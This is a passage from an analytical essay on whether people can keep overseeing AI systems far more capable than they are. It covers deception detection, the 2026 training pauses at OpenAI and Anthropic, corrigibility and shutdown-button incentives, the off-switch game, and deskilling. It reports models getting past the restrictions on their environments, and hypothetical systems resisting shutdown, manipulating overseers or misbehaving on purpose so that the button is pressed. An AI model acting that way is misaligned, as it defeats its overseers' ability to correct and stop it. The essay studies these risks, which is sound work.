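| Judging outcomes | Little for some outcomes, a great deal for others | Records that the system doesn't control |
| Judging plans | Often close to the system's own | Honest explanations, or parts that people can test |
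| Detecting deception | Often close to the system's own | Evidence from another source |

Checking a proof comes closest to passing outright, because a proof assistant's kernel does the same work whoever wrote the proof.

People can refuse to deploy a system, or switch it off, without understanding it. For example, under a rule in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff have 30 minutes to establish that an alarm is false when the company's monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if they don't know what the model was doing. The rule would interrupt more work, though, if more capable models set off more alarms that nobody could explain.

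People can also give these powers away. Rost describes how an AI system's mandate could grow even if its constitution limited it to certain tasks. Legislatures might give it more tasks because it had done the earlier ones well. In a crisis, it might exceed its mandate and receive approval afterwards. Its mandate might also grow because problems rarely fit within one area of responsibility. Each extension could be sensible and democratic, but after enough of them, switching the system off might do more harm than leaving it on.

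Setting goals relies on knowing what people want and have decided, which they may know better than the system does. Gholinejad points out that a more capable coding agent can infer more from a program, but it can't infer a decision that left no trace there or know that the owners have since reversed it. Written goals must be kept up to date, however. If each recorded decision has a 5% chance of being out of date and each change to the program relies on five of them, about 23% of changes rely on at least one outdated decision. People can also ask for the wrong thing because they don't foresee the consequences. For example, a town might ask for faster traffic without realising that it would lose its trees.

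People can judge some outcomes, such as whether a bridge stands, much more easily than others, such as whether a policy caused economic growth. Judging a plan is harder because the results don't exist yet, and the power to do it probably weakens first.

An overseer can sometimes detect deception by someone more skilled than she is. An auditor who could never run a company can still check with its bank whether it has overstated its cash. But when an AI system misrepresents what its advice will lead to in ten years, the overseer has no comparable source to check. If her only evidence is the system's own explanation, a wider capability gap makes deception harder to detect, because a more capable system would be better at predicting what she will believe.

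### The training pauses of 2026

Companies stopped or delayed work on their most capable models several times in 2026:

- In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.
- In September, it stopped training its most capable models again, this time for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.
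- Later that month, it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns (KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*).
- In November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new advanced models (Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

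OpenAI's training pauses followed incidents in which its models got past the restrictions on their working environments. Anthropic's delay didn't follow an incident, according to a passage from Dario Amodei that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

These decisions are good evidence that companies can still stop their systems. To pause a model's training, the companies needed a reason for concern, control of their own machines and a willingness to accept the losses, but they did not have to outthink the model.

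A company could become unwilling to stop its systems long before it loses the ability to, because stopping them takes time and money. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays", and its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also just sold shares to the public, and Scripps News notes that it faces pressure to meet investors' expectations.

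The September pause covered only training and internal use, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI could withdraw a model that hospitals or banks relied on. The companies also acted voluntarily, so their actions are weak evidence of whether a government could make them stop.

Deciding when to restart training takes more judgment than stopping it. Before OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, it used AI agents to test its defences and then repaired the weaknesses they found. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, also found weaknesses in the company's internal system during a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company expects models to do most security work soon. If they do, people will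 still be able to order a pause, but they will rely on AI assessments of when it can safely end.

### Corrigibility

So far, people have been able to stop AI systems whether or not the systems cooperated. If a system could prevent its own shutdown, the power to stop it would depend on its corrigibility, its disposition to accept correction, shutdown and retraining. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, say that a corrigible system must at least:

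1. tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off;
2. not try to manipulate or deceive them;
3. tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least report the fault;
4. preserve people's ability to correct it, including in any new systems it creates.

A system that maximises a fixed objective has a reason to resist changes to that objective. Suppose a railway tells a system to maximise ticket sales, and the system learns that the managers actually wanted satisfied passengers. Learning this gives it no reason to let them correct its objective, because the correction would reduce ticket sales.

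Soares and colleagues argue that if programmers added a penalty for resisting correction, the system would still have an incentive to resist and would look for forms of resistance that the penalty didn't cover. They compare adding the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. They would rather build a system that has no incentive to resist.

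In a simple version of the problem, they imagine a system with a shutdown button. The system values its normal work if nobody presses the button, and it receives a fixed reward *c* for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose its work is worth 10 and there is a 20% chance that somebody presses the button.

- If *c* is 0, the system expects 0.8 × 10 = 8. It would give up 1 point of work to make sure that nobody pressed the button, because it would then get 9.
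- If *c* is 20, it expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12. It now has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by behaving badly on purpose.
- If *c* is 10, it gets 10 either way and has no reason to influence the decision.

Making a system indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed removes the conflict, but it also removes any reason for the system to protect the button. It wouldn't give up even 1 point of work to repair a broken one, so it would fall short of the full definition of corrigibility. In 2015, Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their requirements. Their proofs apply to systems that maximise an exact formula, but today's language models may not behave that way.

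### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the system a positive reason to keep its off switch working. In the game, a robot wants to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide. If she always decides correctly, letting her decide is never worse than acting at once, because she allows the good actions and blocks the bad ones. The robot treats her decision as information about what she wants, which it wouldn't get if lightning switched it off.

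The robot's reason to defer gets weaker as the person makes more mistakes. Suppose an action is worth +10 with a probability of 0.8 and −20 otherwise, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

If the person wrongly blocks a good action or allows a bad one with probability *e*, deferring to her is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*.

The robot therefore does at least as well by deferring if *e* is at most 1/3. As it becomes more confident that the action is good, it tolerates fewer mistakes:

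| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Highest error rate at which it defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 − 12*e* | 33% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01*e* | 0.2% |

Most of the loss at high confidence comes from the overseer blocking good actions. At a confidence of 0.99, even an overseer who caught every bad action could block only about 2% of the good ones before the robot preferred to act alone. She could keep the robot deferring to her by intervening less often. The same conflict appears in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' more forgiving model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

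They illustrate it with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car reliably chooses the right action and the toddler would be a poor judge of its driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. The example is uncomfortable because a far more capable system might see adults the same way. A car company can keep the switch from the toddler and still stop the car remotely, but no overseer more competent than humanity would be there to take over from us.

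But a highly capable system isn't necessarily a confident one. It could predict exactly how a new road would affect a town and still be unsure whether the residents would accept losing their old market to get it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that a person may know an important fact that the robot lacks. Their result therefore depends on how much the system still has to learn from people, and that amount may shrink more slowly than the capability gap grows.

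In both the original off-switch game and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), the person knows what the robot's action is worth to her. Overseers of a far more capable system may know what they want but not whether the system's plan will achieve it. In the original game, the person is also the robot's only source of information about its objective. If the robot could learn what she wanted in another way, it might prefer to do that first and then make the decision itself.

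A less certain robot would have more reason to defer, but it would also be less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, usefulness fell more when the robot had more actions to choose from. They recommend that designers represent the real uncertainty accurately, because too much confidence makes a system hard to correct and too little makes it ineffective.

### Deference that doesn't depend on the calculation

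Developers could try to base a system's deference on a different reason from the one in the game. They may also want the system to defer much more than its own estimate supports, because that estimate could be wrong.

Suppose a system is 99% confident in each action it proposes, but its developers think there is a 10% chance that training gave it the wrong goals, in which case every action it proposes would be worth −20 to people. Letting it act is then worth 0.9 × 9.7 − 0.1 × 20 = 6.73, and having it defer to a person who is wrong with probability *e* is worth 8.91 − 11.09*e*. The developers would want it to defer if *e* were up to about 20%, while the system by its own calculation would defer only if *e* were no more than 2%.

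Uncertainty about the goal won't necessarily remove this difference. Soares and colleagues imagine a system whose goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction but which is unsure what satisfies them. It might conclude that drugs do. If alarmed people tried to switch it off, they would obstruct the goal as the programmers had defined it, so the system would have a reason to resist them.

The developers would therefore want a system that accepts correction even when it is confident the correction is mistaken. Rost sees three ways to get a far more capable system to do so, and none is satisfactory yet. The system could value accepting limits, but that assumes developers have solved the problem of giving it the right values. Its design could make the limits impossible to overcome, but nobody has shown how to do that in a system that capable. Or it could be too weak to overcome them, but then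 it wouldn't be the far more capable system in question. He adds a possible fourth way, in which the system concludes by its own reasoning that keeping people's trust is worthwhile.

I find the first way the most promising, because developers wouldn't have to solve the whole problem of human values. A system could be wrong about medicine or justice and still reliably stop when people told it to. But, as with Hinton's proposal to give AI systems a mother's concern for people, developers would have to confirm that the system's willingness to stop was real while they could still detect a pretence.

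### Checks that fail together

People already oversee institutions whose staff know more than they do. Rost uses six dimensions to compare such institutions with a far more capable AI system in government:

- **Legitimacy:** whether it has a right to its power that people can accept.
- **Accountability:** whether it has to explain itself and can face consequences.
- **Corrigibility:** whether people can correct it or shut it down.
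- **Non-domination:** whether people can contest its power, even if it uses that power kindly.
- **Subsidiarity:** whether it handles only what lower levels of government cannot.
- **Resilience:** whether the rest of government can continue if it fails.

In existing institutions, one check can often make up for another that is weak. For example, legislators can replace the leaders of a central bank that explains itself badly. In the Wisconsin case about COMPAS, judges could consider the program's estimates but couldn't let them determine a sentence. That arrangement works because a judge can still form her own view of the defendant.

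Emergency powers are the closest historical parallel to corrigibility. The Roman Senate could appoint a dictator in a crisis, for at most six months and only to preserve the existing order. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military threat in sixteen days and then resigned. According to Rost, such limits held because the dictator's advantage was bounded, his community expected him to step down, and he would have faced consequences for refusing. Twentieth-century emergency powers often grew and outlasted their emergencies when conditions like these weakened.

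Rost argues that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all depend on people being able to evaluate the institution. People can still do this under a bounded gap, so the checks fail for different reasons. A radical gap removes that ability, so the checks fail together, and adding more checks of this kind helps no more than adding reviewers who all lack the same understanding.

This account is persuasive for checks that require evaluation, but some checks don't. A Roman dictator's term ended after six months without anyone having to judge his work. A permit for an AI system could expire in the same way unless people renewed it. The AI system in Rost's analysis does need regular reauthorisation. Deciding whether to renew a permit would still take judgment, and renewal could become a formality once people depended on the system. But if people were in doubt, the system would at least stop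 by default.

If a permit expired, somebody would still have to be able to disconnect the system and run its services without it.

### The right to decide and the ability to decide well

A nutritionist may know better than a family what they should eat. That is a reason to listen to her, but it doesn't give her the right to choose their dinner. Rost reports that the philosopher David Estlund calls the assumption that expertise confers authority the "expert/boss fallacy". If Estlund is right, no capability gap, however large, by itself transfers authority from people to an AI system.

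Gholinejad takes the same view of software. An agent may predict the consequences of a decision better than any engineer, but the project's owners have to answer for its costs and risks, so the decision is theirs. He thinks more capable agents should make this authority easier to exercise without reducing it.

The strongest objection is that governments exist to produce good results. If an AI system reliably produced more just results than an elected parliament, insisting on parliament's right to decide could lead to deaths. Rost takes this argument seriously but replies that people would need an independent way to tell whether the results were better. They would also need to know whether the measures they used captured what they cared about, and under a radical gap the system might be their only source of this information.

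Keeping the right to decide doesn't guarantee good decisions. A parliament could keep full authority over energy policy and still approve whatever an AI system recommended because no member could assess the alternatives. The right is most valuable for questions that expertise doesn't settle, such as how much more people are willing to pay for cleaner air. Even on those questions, legislators depend on someone else's forecast of the price and the health benefits.

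### Skills that people lose by delegating

Gaube and colleagues warn that delegation can erode the expertise that oversight needs. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts that an AI system drafted. She learned to notice strategic omissions by drafting hundreds of contracts herself, but she no longer drafts any.

People also check less carefully when a system is usually right. The same essay cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots missed problems that the automated system hadn't reported, or followed its faulty prompts. Error rates were around 55% even though the pilots had the information to catch the mistakes.

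In the off-switch game, a system would have less reason to defer to an overseer who lost skill. A system that is 90% sure of its proposals has reason to defer to a lawyer who is wrong 10% of the time. If she loses practice and her error rate rises above the 18% limit, to 20%, the system no longer has that reason.

Airlines have pilots regularly fly without autopilot, and the World Economic Forum essay proposes similar practice for other professions. It recommends asking whether an overseer could still do the job without AI. That standard is sensible for contracts and medical scans, but too strict for work that no person could ever do and for powers such as running a proof checker.

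Unaided practice also preserves the option of refusing or switching off a system. A hospital whose staff can still plan their own shifts can turn off its scheduling system tonight, even if their plans are worse than the system's. If nobody there has planned a shift for ten years, the hospital may keep using a system its managers no longer trust.

### Limiting the gap itself

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed responding more directly by limiting how far AI systems may surpass people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports their argument that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and human capabilities grew. By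 the same reasoning, the limits should fall if people lose the skills that oversight requires.

OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word or word fragment is, on average, equivalent to choosing between ten equally likely ones. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it doesn't measure the gap between a model and its overseers. Two companies could have models with the same perplexity but very different abilities to oversee them. OpenAI also suggests that the conditions for passing the first threshold focus on whether people can still monitor the model, which deals with this problem better. Monitoring has become harder as models have improved.
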